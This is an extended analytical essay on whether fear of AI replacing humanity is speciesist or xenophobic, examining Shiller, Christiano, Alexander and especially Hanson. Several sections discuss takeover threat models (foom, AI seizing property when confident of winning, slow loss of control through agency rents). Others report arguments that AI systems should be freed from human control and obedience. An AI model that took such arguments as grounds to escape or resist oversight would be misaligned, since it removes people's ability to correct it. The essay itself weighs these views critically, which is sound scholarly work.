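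Savulescu answered that people could resist the aliens out of self-interest, even if morality favoured the aliens. Grau objects that Williams had asked whether resistance could be morally right. Elsewhere in the essay, Savulescu allows that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". Singer answered more directly that he would be on the side that does what is right, and he called the contrary impulse tribal. But he also thought it fantastic to suppose that a fair and well-informed judge would ever conclude that the only option was to remove our species.

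Savulescu later returned to the idea in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu 2016), which considers whether we may favour human nature simply because it is ours, as we favour our families, friends or country. He and his colleagues say Williams had suggested something like this without fully developing it.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in 2017, argued for the conclusion that Singer thought so unlikely. His case has five parts:

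1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they wish, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy.
3. When a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we should make it, even if our choice changes who those generations are.
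4. Artificial creatures could live much better lives than humans and make more efficient use of the same resources.
5. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, so the cost to us would be low.

Shiller concludes that once such creatures are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and devote our resources to them. We would do this by having artificial children instead of natural ones, or by letting each human generation be much smaller than the last. He rules out force and doesn't want to bar anyone from having natural children. He says only that replacement would be the "good and decent" thing to do, and leaves open whether it is a duty.

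Shiller's case for the third premise starts from the fact that large decisions change which people are born, because they affect who meets whom and when they have children. If we wreck the climate, the people who suffer from it may owe their existence to the policies that wrecked it, so they can't easily say we made them worse off. Most of us still think wrecking it would be wrong. Shiller infers that what matters is how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. He then argues that if we must not choose a much worse future for a small gain, we should also make a small sacrifice for a much better one.

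To illustrate the fourth premise, suppose that the land, energy and materials that support one human life with a wellbeing of 50 could support four artificial lives with a wellbeing of 90 each. The same resources would then produce 360 units of wellbeing instead of 50.

Shiller considers three objections. The first is that our imperfections give life its depth. He replies that designers could include whatever imperfections help, and that we are unlikely to have evolved exactly the right amount of misery. The second is that it would be better to improve human beings. He thinks it will be easier to start from scratch than to repair bodies that weren't designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. The third is that humanity contributes to diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that a token number of humans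 could remain in small communities.

That last concession weakens the conclusion. If humans kept one bundle in every hundred in the example above, the average yield would fall from 360 to 356.9, a loss of less than 1 per cent. The argument may support giving artificial creatures most of the world's resources, but it gives only a weak reason to do without the last human communities.

The fifth premise is the weakest step, because Shiller judges how bad extinction would be mainly by the comfort of the last generation. If a council painlessly closed a village by letting nobody under fifty move in, the remaining villagers might have excellent care and good company, and still lose something they cared about when the school shut and no one was left to take over the orchards. Shiller compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. But he and Williams disagree about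 whether it is that sort of bias, so Shiller can't leave the attachment out when he weighs the harm of extinction without first showing that it is.

His opening remark about AI risk is that there is "something selfish" about the fear that we might be unable to predict or control machines smarter than ourselves. But his first two premises assume that the builders have enough control to produce minds that are caring, loyal and wise. People who fear AI doubt that anyone will have that control, so they could accept his whole argument for replacement by such minds and still fear the systems that companies actually build.

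### A being that matters and a being to trust with the future

In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two properties that an AI might have. It might be a "moral patient", meaning that its welfare counts for its own sake, for instance because it can suffer. Or it might have preferences whose satisfaction we would regard as morally good. An AI with good enough preferences could be what he called a good successor, even if nobody had trained it to do what humans want.

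A being can have either property without the other. A sadistic dictator can suffer, and his doctor should treat his pain, but it isn't prejudice to keep him out of office. A machine that felt nothing might still use its power to create a world full of happy and interesting lives. Christiano thought the two properties were connected in complex and subtle ways, but that the second matters more for the long-run future. A ruler's preferences may shape everyone else's lives, so they can matter more than its own feelings.

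Christiano's question leaves open the possibility that non-humans could be acceptable successors. He discussed an admittedly implausible plan in which people simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation, then show its members the real world and give them control of it. The builders could first test whether the members of this civilisation would treat others decently. Even so, he strongly preferred building an aligned AI to building one that was probably a good successor. People who keep control can think for longer and hand it over later, but once they hand it over, they may be unable to take it back.

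The charge of speciesism is that someone gives too little weight to a machine's interests. People who make the charge often go on to conclude that a future belonging only to machines would be fine, as Page allegedly did within a couple of sentences in Musk's version of their quarrel. Even if the charge is fair, that conclusion doesn't follow, because it depends on what the machines would do with such a future. Shiller avoids this error by specifying that his artificial creatures will be good as well as happy.

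Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a less clear case. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expects unaligned AIs to be conscious and to share human social and moral concepts, so he sees little reason to think them less deserving of life and liberty. If they are conscious, that is a serious argument for protecting them, but it isn't enough to justify trusting them with the future. They could understand moral concepts without caring about them, as a swindler understands honesty. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he also suggests that people undervalue unaligned AI because they picture a machine obsessed with paperclips. He may be right that this picture is a stereotype, but only evidence about actual systems can show how misleading it is.

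Conversely, people who refuse to hand the future over to machines can end up ignoring the machines' welfare. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting them threaten humanity. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, note that such systems might have rights that aligning them would violate. The accusation of speciesism is most serious here. Someone who would never reshape a human mind to make it safer, but would do it to an equally sensitive machine without hesitation, owes an explanation. He may be able to justify the difference on the grounds that the machine might be far more dangerous, but that reason concerns its power rather than its species.

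### Alexander's conditions for a successor

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander starts from the quarrel between Page and Musk and lists what he would want from a successor, beginning with consciousness. If we are lucky, he writes, any mind able to outcompete us will be at least as conscious as we are. If we are unlucky, only a few ways of processing information produce consciousness, and the mind that outcompetes us may lack it. He points out that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them.

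Alexander would also be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly many distinct individuals. Companies already run millions of copies of the same model, but he isn't sure whether a group of them working together would be more like a nation or a hive mind. He also wants successors to have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. An AI may have some of these without the others, since almost any ambitious machine would have a use for physics but could build excellent factories without any interest in music.

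None of these conditions involves DNA, so an alien or a machine could meet them all. In that sense, the list is free of species bias. The condition of consciousness is easy to defend to an outsider, because a world without it would contain nobody who could enjoy anything. The brain-wave evidence needs more care, because brain waves may be a good sign of consciousness in humans but a poor one in machines. Similarly, fluent English is a poor test of intelligence in someone who grew up speaking Korean.

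The other conditions depend more on human tastes. A hive mind might have a rich inner life and see our separateness as a misfortune. Williams would have asked why individuality and art are on the list, and the answer is probably that we love them. This makes Alexander's test less neutral than it first appears, though not necessarily prejudiced, because any judgment about a good future has to start from some values.

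We can check Alexander's test for a double standard by applying it to human beings. Suppose our descendants joined their brains into a single mind and lost interest in music. If Alexander accepted them because they had human ancestors but rejected a machine with the same character, he would be judging by ancestry. His test would be demanding but fair if he rejected both. Erik Hoel, in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, openly favors the human and makes keeping the future human a moral axiom. Yet he passes this check. One of his examples of an inhuman future is a planetary mind to which the murder of an individual would mean nothing, and on his view such a mind would be no more acceptable if it had grown out of our own great-grandchildren.

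## 2018 to 2023: the argument that our descendants will not share our values either

Hoel's planetary mind is a deliberately extreme example of a descendant we might reject. Hanson thinks ordinary history will produce others even without AI. In a February 2018 blog post on value drift, he asked why people who worry about it should focus on machines.

He began by arguing that the outcome in any place depends on what the actors there want, how much power each of them has, and what nature allows. If a wood becomes a car park, the villagers may have come to care more about parking, the few who always wanted a car park may have taken over the council, or a disease may have killed the trees. Only a change in what the villagers want is value drift, though a change of council would be just as bad for anyone who loved the wood.

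Hanson thought that values had drifted through history in something like a random walk, and he saw no obvious limit to how far they could go. In a random walk, chance sets the direction of each step, and the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. Someone taking one-metre steps this way will typically be about ten metres from the start after a hundred steps, and about a hundred metres away after ten thousand.

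One reader of the post asked how many dimensions the walk has. A random walker on a line or a square grid is certain to return to the starting point eventually, but in three dimensions the chance is about one in three, and each further dimension lowers it. Views on divorce may therefore return to what they were a century ago, but an outlook consisting of hundreds of such views almost certainly won't.

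Hanson argued that even without AI, human culture already lets people hold a very wide range of values, and that genetic engineering will widen it. Ems, which are computer emulations of human brains, would inherit this flexibility and might add to it by altering their brains directly. He granted that AI systems not copied from brains could in principle hold any values. But he expected that in the shorter term they would work alongside humans and in jobs that humans once did, so he didn't see how they would make value drift much worse.

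Hanson conceded that AI may bring faster change, and that this matters to people who care about the future but give less weight to each later year. Suppose a woman discounts the future by 2 per cent a year. A shift in values a hundred years away gets about 13 per cent of the weight she gives to the present. If change becomes fifty times faster, the same shift arrives in two years and gets 96 per cent, so it should trouble her about seven times as much. Hanson answered that altruistic people ought to discount by the amount of change, not by the number of years. That seems right if she cares less about people in the distant future because they will be strangers to her. It is less convincing if she cares most about people alive now, since faster change brings the shift within their lifetimes.

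According to notes in the Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, Hanson suggested in a later talk that the term "value drift" itself makes people anxious. Textbook decision theory treats beliefs as changeable and values as fixed, so the term sounds like an anchor coming loose. But when people talk about their values, they often mean something that changes more easily, such as their faction's position. Our needs for food, sleep and shelter have stayed the same, while our laws and mission statements have changed a great deal.

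This distinction also helps Hanson's opponents. If most of the change so far has been in laws and slogans, history doesn't show that the anchors will drift. Someone could then be unworried by new slogans and still fear a machine with different anchors. Even if Hanson is right that human drift is as bad as anything AI would add, people could respond by worrying more about human drift instead of less about AI.

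### The three premises

Hanson made a fuller argument in the spring of 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a public worry. In a blog post written shortly before his April essay for Quillette, he claimed that "our default future was never going to be aligned", even without AI. He relied on three assumptions:

1. Humans are culturally very plastic, so people with much the same biology can live by very different values, beliefs and customs.
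2. Over the last hundred thousand years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.
3. The worldwide rate of technological and economic change will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

Hanson credited anthropologists with showing the first of these in detail. He had long been interested in it, and had titled his review of a book by the Harvard scholar Joseph Henrich "How Plastic Are Values?", according to Harvard University's *Robin Hanson reviews The Secret of Our Success on Overcoming Bias*. He supported the prediction of faster growth with past trends and what he considered the best theories.

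Hanson argued that if growth speeds up and culture keeps pace with it, culture will change much faster than it does now, and that human nature is too plastic to stop the change early. He concluded that our descendants will soon have very different values, which makes them "unaligned". If this happens soon enough, they will share the world with people alive today. Hanson expected the two groups to be in conflict, with the descendants holding more of the power.

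The word "unaligned" makes this conclusion sound worse than it may be. By Hanson's strict standard, an aligned system always does exactly what we would have wanted, even when we are absent and could hardly say what we wanted. No human child has ever met that standard. A grandson who gives up meat fails it, as does one who plans to murder his grandparents, but only the second is frightening. The premises support the prediction that our descendants will differ from us, but we need a further argument to show that the differences will make them dangerous.

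### What a fiftyfold speed-up would mean

Suppose the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and culture changes by an amount *c* with each doubling. If growth becomes *s* times faster, the economy will double *sT*/15 times in *T* years, and culture will change by *c* × *sT*/15.

| Speed-up | Economy doubles every | Doublings in a decade | A decade's change equals, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
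| None | 15 years | 0.67 | 10 years |
| 50 times | 110 days | 33 | 500 years |
| 100 times | 55 days | 67 | 1,000 years |

Hanson also wrote of a world where a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at current rates. That takes a hundredfold speed-up, twice the minimum he assumed. If culture does track the economy, a decade in that world would bring seven or eight times as much change as the past thousand years have. World output has grown perhaps a few hundredfold since the year 1000, which is only eight or nine doublings, while a thousand years at current rates would bring 67.

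Growth this fast probably couldn't last. An economy that doubled every 110 days for a decade would end up about ten billion times as large, and physical limits might well stop it sooner. But even two years at that speed would multiply output by about a hundred and bring a century's worth of cultural change, which is enough to leave many living people badly out of step with the culture around them.

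In the random walk from Hanson's earlier post, chance sets the direction of each cultural change. Fifty times as many changes in a decade would take values only about seven times as far from where they started, because many of the changes would cancel out. Values would move fifty times as far only if they moved steadily in one direction, and Hanson would then need to explain why they would.

### Whether culture keeps pace with the economy

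The broad historical record supports the claim that technology and culture change together. After people took up farming, they settled in one place, larger states arose, slavery became common, and distinctions of rank and sex hardened. Hunter-gatherers would have disliked much of this, and nobody chose it as a whole. Farmers' values seem to have followed largely from their new way of life, since they didn't take up farming because they had come to favour slavery or inequality. Industry later brought another burst of change within a few generations.

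That order of events supports Hanson's premise about pace but fits poorly with a random walk. If technology favours some values over others, fast growth may push people toward those values, and not just further from the values they started with. One reader of Hanson's 2018 post pointed out that Hanson's book *The Age of Em* predicts that ems will come to have values like those of farmers. If that is right, an economy can grow very fast and still bring back values that our ancestors would have recognised.

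At a smaller scale the match is looser. Vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in China for centuries, even compared with southern China, where the climate and crops are more like India's. Europe stayed mainly Christian and the Middle East mainly Muslim for more than a thousand years, through large economic changes in both. Russian life changed abruptly in the 1990s while the Russian economy shrank. China is perhaps the best test of faster growth, because its economy doubled every seven or eight years for three decades after 1980, about twice the worldwide pace. Families, work and city life changed enormously there, but nobody can measure cultural change well enough to know whether they changed twice as fast as elsewhere. Even if they did, twice as fast is much less than fifty times as fast.

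A single rate of cultural change may not exist, because values change in several ways at once. Nickel's *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* draws on a scheme that Rescher proposed more than five decades ago. A society may acquire or abandon a value, spread it to different people, rank it higher or lower, apply it to new things, or change the standard for meeting it. For example, earlier generations thought one bath a week was enough and later ones shower every day, but both valued cleanliness. A society could go through many such changes and keep nearly everything its ancestors cared about.

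When the AI researcher Katja Grace asked Hanson whether human values had really changed that much, he listed gender, family, work, religion, fashion and cosmology, according to the paraphrase in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*. These changes differ in importance. Fashion has changed almost completely since 1600, but few people think anything important was lost, while changes in religion were much more serious to the people who lived through them. Without a measure of how much each change matters, the same history can support the view that our descendants will be alien to us or that they will be much like us. Some critics add that human biology keeps our values within limits that needn't apply to machines.

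Biology also limits how fast human culture can change. The economy now doubles less than twice in the roughly 25 years between parents and children. If it doubled every 110 days, it would double 83 times in that period. For human culture to keep up, adults would have to revise their values repeatedly, or newcomers with different values would have to arrive much faster than babies grow up. Some adults do change their minds about important things, but most cultural change probably happens as young people replace old ones.

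The economy also probably could not double every 110 days if it depended on workers who take twenty years to raise and train. Machines would have to do most of the work, either as AI systems or as ems. Assuming a fiftyfold speed-up therefore means assuming the machine minds that Hanson had said we could ignore. He can answer that ems count as human descendants because they begin as copies of particular people. But most people who say they trust their descendants more than AI are thinking of grandchildren, and a grandchild born at the start of that decade would be only ten when it ended.

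### How close this future is to foom

Hanson then compared this future with foom, the scenario that most worried his Twitter followers. In the version he considered, the AI's values change and it kills everyone. He thought the two futures were similar, but listed three main differences.

One difference is that an AI comes from metal and mathematics, while human descendants come from carbon, sex and parenting. Hanson asked whether this could really matter so much. The metal probably doesn't matter, for the reasons Savulescu gave about the silicon neighbours. Parenting may matter more, since it is one of the main ways people pass on their values.

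People who fear foom also expect change to happen much faster than in Hanson's default future, and he considers that implausible. But many people's fear of AI doesn't depend on foom. In *linkpost what are reasonable ai fears by robin hanson 2023*, a LessWrong discussion of his Quillette essay, one commenter objected that the popular answer in a survey Hanson used also covered many slower scenarios. Someone who fears one of those scenarios could agree with Hanson about foom and still be afraid.

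He also admitted that a single AI would be less likely than a whole world of descendants to respect the property of obsolete humans. But he thought that even in the default future, the retirement on savings he had imagined in 2009 was far from assured if a decade brought a thousand years' worth of cultural change. His argument therefore makes AI look more familiar and the human future more dangerous.

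One reader noticed that Hanson's list doesn't single out the death of every human as a difference between the scenarios, though it is probably the main difference for most people who fear AI. Someone may accept that her great-grandchildren will find her ridiculous, but object strongly if something kills her family and she never has any.

In notes he added to the post, Hanson reported that most people who responded were far more worried about unaligned AI than about unaligned humans, because they presumed that humans would still share much more of what we value, but that they couldn't really explain why. He said their view implies that human descendants are far less likely to kill earlier generations, even if culture starts to change much faster, and asked readers how sure they were of that.

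If someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that human descendants would kill the old and a 20 per cent chance that AI would, he has good reason to worry more about AI, even though he can't rule out either. There is some historical support for this view, since cultures have changed unusually fast since industry arrived, and over the same period many countries introduced pensions and medical care for old people. There are terrible exceptions, such as the Chinese students who beat teachers to death in 1966. But the old people in all these cases could still vote, work or command armies, or had relatives who could. Nobody has observed how the young treat their elders when the elders are economically useless and the young are thousands of times richer.

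Hanson returned to this comparison when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book on AI risk. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) paraphrases one of their core arguments as the claim that knowing evolution or training produced a mind tells you little about what it will want in other conditions. People living through a fiftyfold speed-up would also be far from the conditions that shaped them, so anyone who uses this argument against AI should explain why it applies less strongly to people. A partial explanation is that future babies would still have much the same brains as babies now and would still depend on adults for food and comfort. That gives little reassurance about ems, which might rewrite their own brains.

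### If the public could see the future

Hanson's argument against a pause on AI begins with a pattern he noticed over four decades among futurists and their audiences. Most people are vaguely optimistic about the distant future but become deeply uncomfortable when somebody describes it in plausible detail. They usually reassure themselves that such things are science fiction and can't really happen. Language models made that harder to believe, because people could now talk to a machine that was difficult to tell from a person.

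He thought this moment of clarity was dangerous. In his view, people have always feared change, and most would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. If those changes were good on balance, we owe our progress partly to ignorance. A public that votes to stop AI may also vote to stop the next big change, and the one after that, until progress stops.

This reasoning is awkward because we judge past changes good by values that those changes gave us. Drift in almost any direction would look like progress to people who had come to like where it led. Hanson's argument is stronger for gains that our ancestors would also have welcomed, such as far more of their children surviving. But a medieval farmer who would have wanted vaccines might still have refused to give up his religion, and he could have been right by his own values, even after full reflection.

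Hanson later grew less confident that change will turn out well if left alone. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, an interview about cultural drift, he worries that cultures now change even their deepest values. On his George Mason University page, he names cultural drift as the underlying cause of the worldwide fall in fertility. If a society can drift into having too few children to sustain itself, the public may sometimes be right to distrust a change it sees clearly.

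His main precedent is nuclear energy. He wrote that fifty years earlier the public thought it had an unusually vivid view of a nuclear future and "basically voted no". He said something similar had happened more recently with the genetic engineering of humans. In a few places people literally voted on nuclear energy, and in a 1978 referendum Austrians narrowly rejected a finished power station. Rejecting nuclear energy did harm, because many countries went on burning coal, which kills large numbers of people through air pollution.

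But the example doesn't show that one refusal leads to the next. France built dozens of reactors in the same period, and in the United States rising costs and weaker demand for electricity did much to stop construction. The countries that turned against nuclear power went on to accept personal computers, mobile phones and the internet, even though these changed daily life far more than a new kind of power station would have. The public seems to have refused one technology it associated with bombs and radiation, not change in general. Hanson could reply that people accepted the internet because they didn't foresee what it would do. That may be so, but then we need a case in which people clearly foresaw a great change and mostly liked what they saw, and clear cases are hard to find on either side.

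A pause also need not be permanent. The 2023 petition asked for six months, during which an economy that doubles every 15 years grows by a little over 2 per cent. Temporary measures do sometimes last, and Hanson could fairly say that people who wanted a pause until AI was fully aligned were demanding something close to impossible. His warning applies much better to that demand than to a delay with a fixed end and a checkable purpose.

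In the Quillette essay, Hanson argues that people who like the present and can't be confident where change will take them may want to stop changing altogether, or to create central powers strong enough to control change worldwide and allow only what most people approve. He treats this as a proposal about the future in general and doesn't see AI as the fundamental problem. A single country couldn't carry it out, because rivals that kept changing would soon outgrow it. According to a comment on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, Hanson fears this would produce a "quiet civilization" that might not settle other stars within the next billion years.

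Hanson is probably right that stopping all value drift would require something like a world government. That government would also carry some of the danger that people see in foom, since a single power would decide what everyone else's future may contain. But people who fear AI don't have to stop all drift. Under a 1987 treaty, governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they did so without a common government. AI would be harder to regulate because software is easier to copy and hide than refrigerant, and because countries expect to gain far more from AI. Still, counting computer chips would require much less government power than approving every new religion, fashion and form of family.

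The fact that humanity has never controlled its future does not settle the matter either. No one directed the move from hunting to farming, but later generations could still change course, and after thousands of years they abolished slavery in most of the world. AI might end that ability if machines made the important decisions and people could not overrule them. A world government that locked in present values to protect us from the machines might end it too.

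## 2023: the comparison with foreigners and immigrants

Descendants mostly take over once we are old or dead, while foreigners live at the same time as we do and may want the same jobs, houses and land. Hanson's other accusation, that people who fear AI treat it like a hostile foreigner, therefore needs separate support.

The idea was in print before Hanson took it up. Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017), an essay by a psychologist, traced the fear of AI to a time before courts and police, when unfamiliar people were often dangerous. Even an abandoned campsite was a reason to be nervous. It made sense to be more nervous when the strangers seemed stronger, so the tracks of twenty people were scarier than the tracks of one, and a sophisticated weapon was scarier than a fishing pole. The psychologist suggested that this may be why people worry in particular about "strong" AI, meaning AI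 with something like human intelligence.

The essay's evidence is how people imagine aliens and ghosts. Film aliens cross the galaxy to take what human invaders would take, and in ghost stories, dying turns an ordinary person into a remorseless killer. These examples show that people readily imagine malice in unfamiliar minds, but they don't show that the fear of AI has no other basis.

The psychologist also argued that intelligence doesn't make a creature aggressive, since pandas and sloths are much smarter than wasps but gentler. The psychologist added that evolution takes a very long time to produce aggression, and that we will shape AI to serve us, as we did with dogs. But people who worry about AI point out that a machine needn't hate anyone to do great harm. Dogs are a better example than pandas or sloths, since breeders did produce clever, mostly gentle animals, but this took thousands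 of years, and the breeders were always more powerful than the dogs.

In *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, Hanson gives another reason why evolution would favour distrust of outsiders. Similar creatures often form groups that breed together, and natural selection then favours members who side with one another. He says he based his diagnosis partly on a dozen hour-long recorded conversations about AI. He thinks once people are frightened enough, they stop caring how unlikely the danger is, because "any chance feels too high".

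A dozen conversations can suggest a diagnosis but can't confirm it, especially since people who will debate an economist for an hour aren't typical. Worrying about a small chance isn't always a sign of panic either. Hanson put the probability of foom at much less than 1 per cent. If it were 0.1 per cent, and foom killed all eight billion of us, the expected number of deaths would be eight million, which could alarm someone who has no feelings about outsiders.

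### What psychologists have measured

If a general distrust of outsiders lies behind the fear of AI, people who are hostile to foreigners should also tend to fear machines. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reported twelve studies with 31,581 participants. In seven of them, which used American and European data from 1986 to 2017, people who worried more about automation also had more negative attitudes to immigrants. Further studies linked worry about automation to support for stricter immigration policies, and suggested that a belief that immigrants threaten both people's livelihoods and their way of life explains the link. There was also experimental evidence that automation may lead people to discriminate more against immigrants when a company has to lay off staff.

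These results fit Hanson's diagnosis, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that people who fear losing their jobs resent every rival for them. The experiments also test whether thinking about machines makes people harsher towards immigrants, whereas Hanson claims the influence runs the other way, from an old wariness of strangers to a fear of machines.

By contrast, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) found that people who were more anxious about robot workers were less anxious about human outsiders. Their paper, *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, reported six studies with 3,312 participants. Reminding people of the robot workforce reduced their prejudice, made them more willing to accept outsiders as leaders or relatives, and led them to divide wages more equally in an economic simulation. The researchers suggested that this happens because robots draw attention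 to what all humans have in common.

Both sets of findings may be right. A threatened layoff makes workers compete with one another, while a general reminder of robots may make differences between people seem small. Hanson could cite the second set as support, since it resembles his description of people who used to distrust one another uniting against machines. But those findings are also evidence against the suggestion that people who fear machines are simply the kind of people who dislike foreigners.

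In *Can We Control It?* (2017), Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck showed people videos of robots that supposedly either could or could not disregard human commands. Viewers found the independent robots more threatening to human jobs, safety and resources, and to people's sense that humans are unique. Someone with no prejudice could reasonably share the concern about safety and control, because a machine that can ignore an order to stop is more dangerous than one that can't.

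None of these three papers measured fear of catastrophe. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) did, in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them worry more about it, but no less about immediate harms. So researchers can measure the two fears separately. But Hoes and Gilardi were not studying prejudice. To test Hanson's diagnosis, someone would have to find out whether people who distrust foreigners are also more likely to expect AI to kill everyone, and whether this remains true among people who know the technical arguments.

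### Trade, and the alternative to trade

Hanson proposes trade as the remedy for othering. In the April 2023 Quillette essay, he defends using economics to think about AI because most economic theory describes abstract agents who always make the best possible move, and so doesn't depend on the agents being human.

Economists have a well-known argument that trade helps even a party who is worse at everything. Suppose an AI system can make 100 tools or 50 loaves in an hour, and a baker can make one tool or two loaves. The AI system gives up two tools for each loaf it makes, while the baker gives up only half a tool. If they swap one tool for one loaf, the AI system gives up one tool per loaf instead of two, and the baker gets two tools for an hour of baking instead of the one he could have made himself.

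Even with the same figures, this might not be enough. The AI system will never give more than two tools for a loaf, so the baker can never earn more than four tools an hour. If his food and rent cost five tools an hour, he can't live on his work, even though both sides gain from every exchange. A stronger trader may also gain more by taking than by trading. If the bakery's land would be worth more with a data centre on it, the AI system would do better to take the land than to buy the bread, unless something stopped it.

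Hanson's appeal to history has good examples. France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority in the early 1950s, after three wars in seventy-five years, and have not fought since. But Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before 1914 and went to war anyway. Hanson also contrasts bringing enemies into our world with controlling them, but the victors of 1945 did both in West Germany and Japan, two of the most successful cases. They disarmed and occupied both countries before those countries became rich trading partners.

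### Why people don't seize each other's property

Hanson does not rely on goodwill to protect people who trade with powerful AI systems. He thinks any group that believes it has enough force for the moment might attempt a "grabby" revolution, in which a coalition takes other people's assets as well as its own freedom. He expects developers to build AI systems that think and act roughly as humans do, since the systems will have to fit into jobs designed for humans. But, as in his example of workers and the retired, he puts more weight on punishment, disapproval and the fear of being the next victim.

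The evidence about people is mixed. When Montreal's police went on strike for a day in October 1969, robbers held up banks and crowds looted shops, which suggests that fear of arrest had been restraining quite a few people. Most residents did neither. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that belief in the law's legitimacy affected their behaviour more than fear of punishment did. But he asked about everyday offences such as speeding and littering, and revolutions may be different.

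A small calculation shows when the answer matters. Suppose a group would gain 100 by a successful seizure and lose 100 by a failed one, and that setting a bad precedent would cost it another 20 either way. If *p* is the chance of success and *c* is what the group's conscience would make it suffer, seizure pays when

100*p* > 100(1 − *p*) + 20 + *c*.

A group without a conscience will attack once its chance of success passes 60 per cent. A group with *c* = 50 will wait until the chance reaches 85 per cent, and one with *c* = 100 will never attack. While the chance stays below 60 per cent, none of the three groups attacks. An economist who studied only societies in that range would conclude that conscience hardly matters, which is true of those societies.

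Hanson's argument therefore works well for a world where AI systems are too weak, or too divided, to be confident of winning. People who fear AI are usually thinking of a world where *p* is close to 1. Law doesn't help much there, because the AI systems could defeat the people who enforce it. Asking more about an AI system's conscience than about a neighbour's is therefore not a double standard. People who fear AI would have the same reason to ask about the conscience of a general who commanded the only army.

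Hanson also considers a slower loss, in which AI systems in important posts might collect what economists call "agency rents" for decades, until humans still lived comfortably but no longer ran their civilisation. An agency rent is what a manager gains when the owner can't see what he is doing, and so must either put up with some self-serving or pay him enough to discourage it. Some people fear that these rents would grow as AI systems became more intelligent than their owners. Hanson replies that the economic literature doesn't support this, but that literature is about people who manage other people, so it is weak evidence about owners who can barely follow their manager's work.

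### Freedom and wages for AI systems

Hanson would let AI systems own themselves, and he argues that this would cost humans very little. If an AI worker earns ten dollars an hour and its hardware and electricity cost four, people will keep adding copies until the extra workers push the wage down to a little over four dollars. An owner who collects that wage and pays those bills then makes almost no profit, so he loses very little by freeing the worker. He may even gain if free workers try harder.

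The calculation assumes that many suppliers compete. A company with the only system good enough for some job can limit the number of copies and charge far more than they cost to run, so it would lose a great deal by freeing them. Somebody also has to pay for creating the first copy. Hanson counts patents among the assets that people could go on owning, so an AI system might be legally free but have to pay a licence fee on its own design for as long as it ran, which may not amount to freedom.

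Cheap copies would also lower human wages. If a four-dollar copy can do a bookkeeper's job, no employer will pay her much more than four dollars, and she can't live on that. Hanson accepts this. He divides the world into three groups: the AI systems, the people who own them or the things they need, and everyone else. He says almost everyone today belongs to the third group. If the change came suddenly and charity fell short, most humans might starve. He proposes insurance that would pay out if AI took most jobs. The third group's survival would then depend on contracts and property law, at a time when its members had nothing else to bargain with.

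Hanson also warns that enslaving AI systems could cause the disaster people fear. If they resented it and revolted, they could do terrible damage, and relations with them might never recover. He thinks the main danger is that we will refuse them freedom because we are afraid. This worry has some historical basis, since slaveholders often answered the fear of revolt with harsher rules, which gave enslaved people more reason to revolt. But freeing a system prevents a revolt only if captivity was its reason to revolt. A system that wanted the land and the power stations would still want them after its release, and would be better able to take them. His advice is also limited to systems that could plausibly resent being enslaved, so following it requires knowing which systems those are.

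Hanson's later post *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* extends the complaint from ownership to control. Some people want to keep digital minds, whether ems or AI systems, obedient to humans and to stop their cultures from moving away from ours. Hanson says this looks "a lot like slavery". He points out that we teach our children when they are young and then let each generation change its culture as it likes. He would give digital minds the same freedom to try different jobs and ways of life.

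One reader asked about a mind that wanted nothing more than to clean houses for almost no pay. Hanson answered that cleaning houses for subsistence wages is not slavery, and that his main criterion is whether digital minds are allowed to evolve their own culture. This is an odd criterion, because enslaved people in the Americas created their own music, religious practices and languages while their owners could still sell their children. A monk who accepts strict rules about what he may read and say is not a slave, because he is free to leave. The lack of a right to leave, to refuse work and to be safe from sale seems closer to what made slavery wrong. We could give an AI system some of these rights without letting it run a power grid or an army.

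Hanson expects the cultures of free digital minds to dominate the world quickly. He can't understand why anyone thinks they would then exterminate humans, and he told a reader that farmers didn't exterminate all foragers and that industrial societies haven't exterminated traditional farmers. But the foragers who survived mostly lived in deserts, dense forests and the far north, where farmers had little use for the land. Their survival is little reassurance to people who live on good land with water and electricity nearby.

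### Whether AI systems would take the same side

Much of the fear of AI assumes that AI systems would act together against people. People who other a group tend to picture its members as all alike, and Matthew Barnett thinks this part of Hanson's complaint about othering deserves more attention. Barnett points out that clever people could band together and defeat everybody else, but they don't, because they have different interests and hardly think of themselves as a group. He expects AI systems to be similarly divided, and most future conflicts to have humans and AI systems on both sides.

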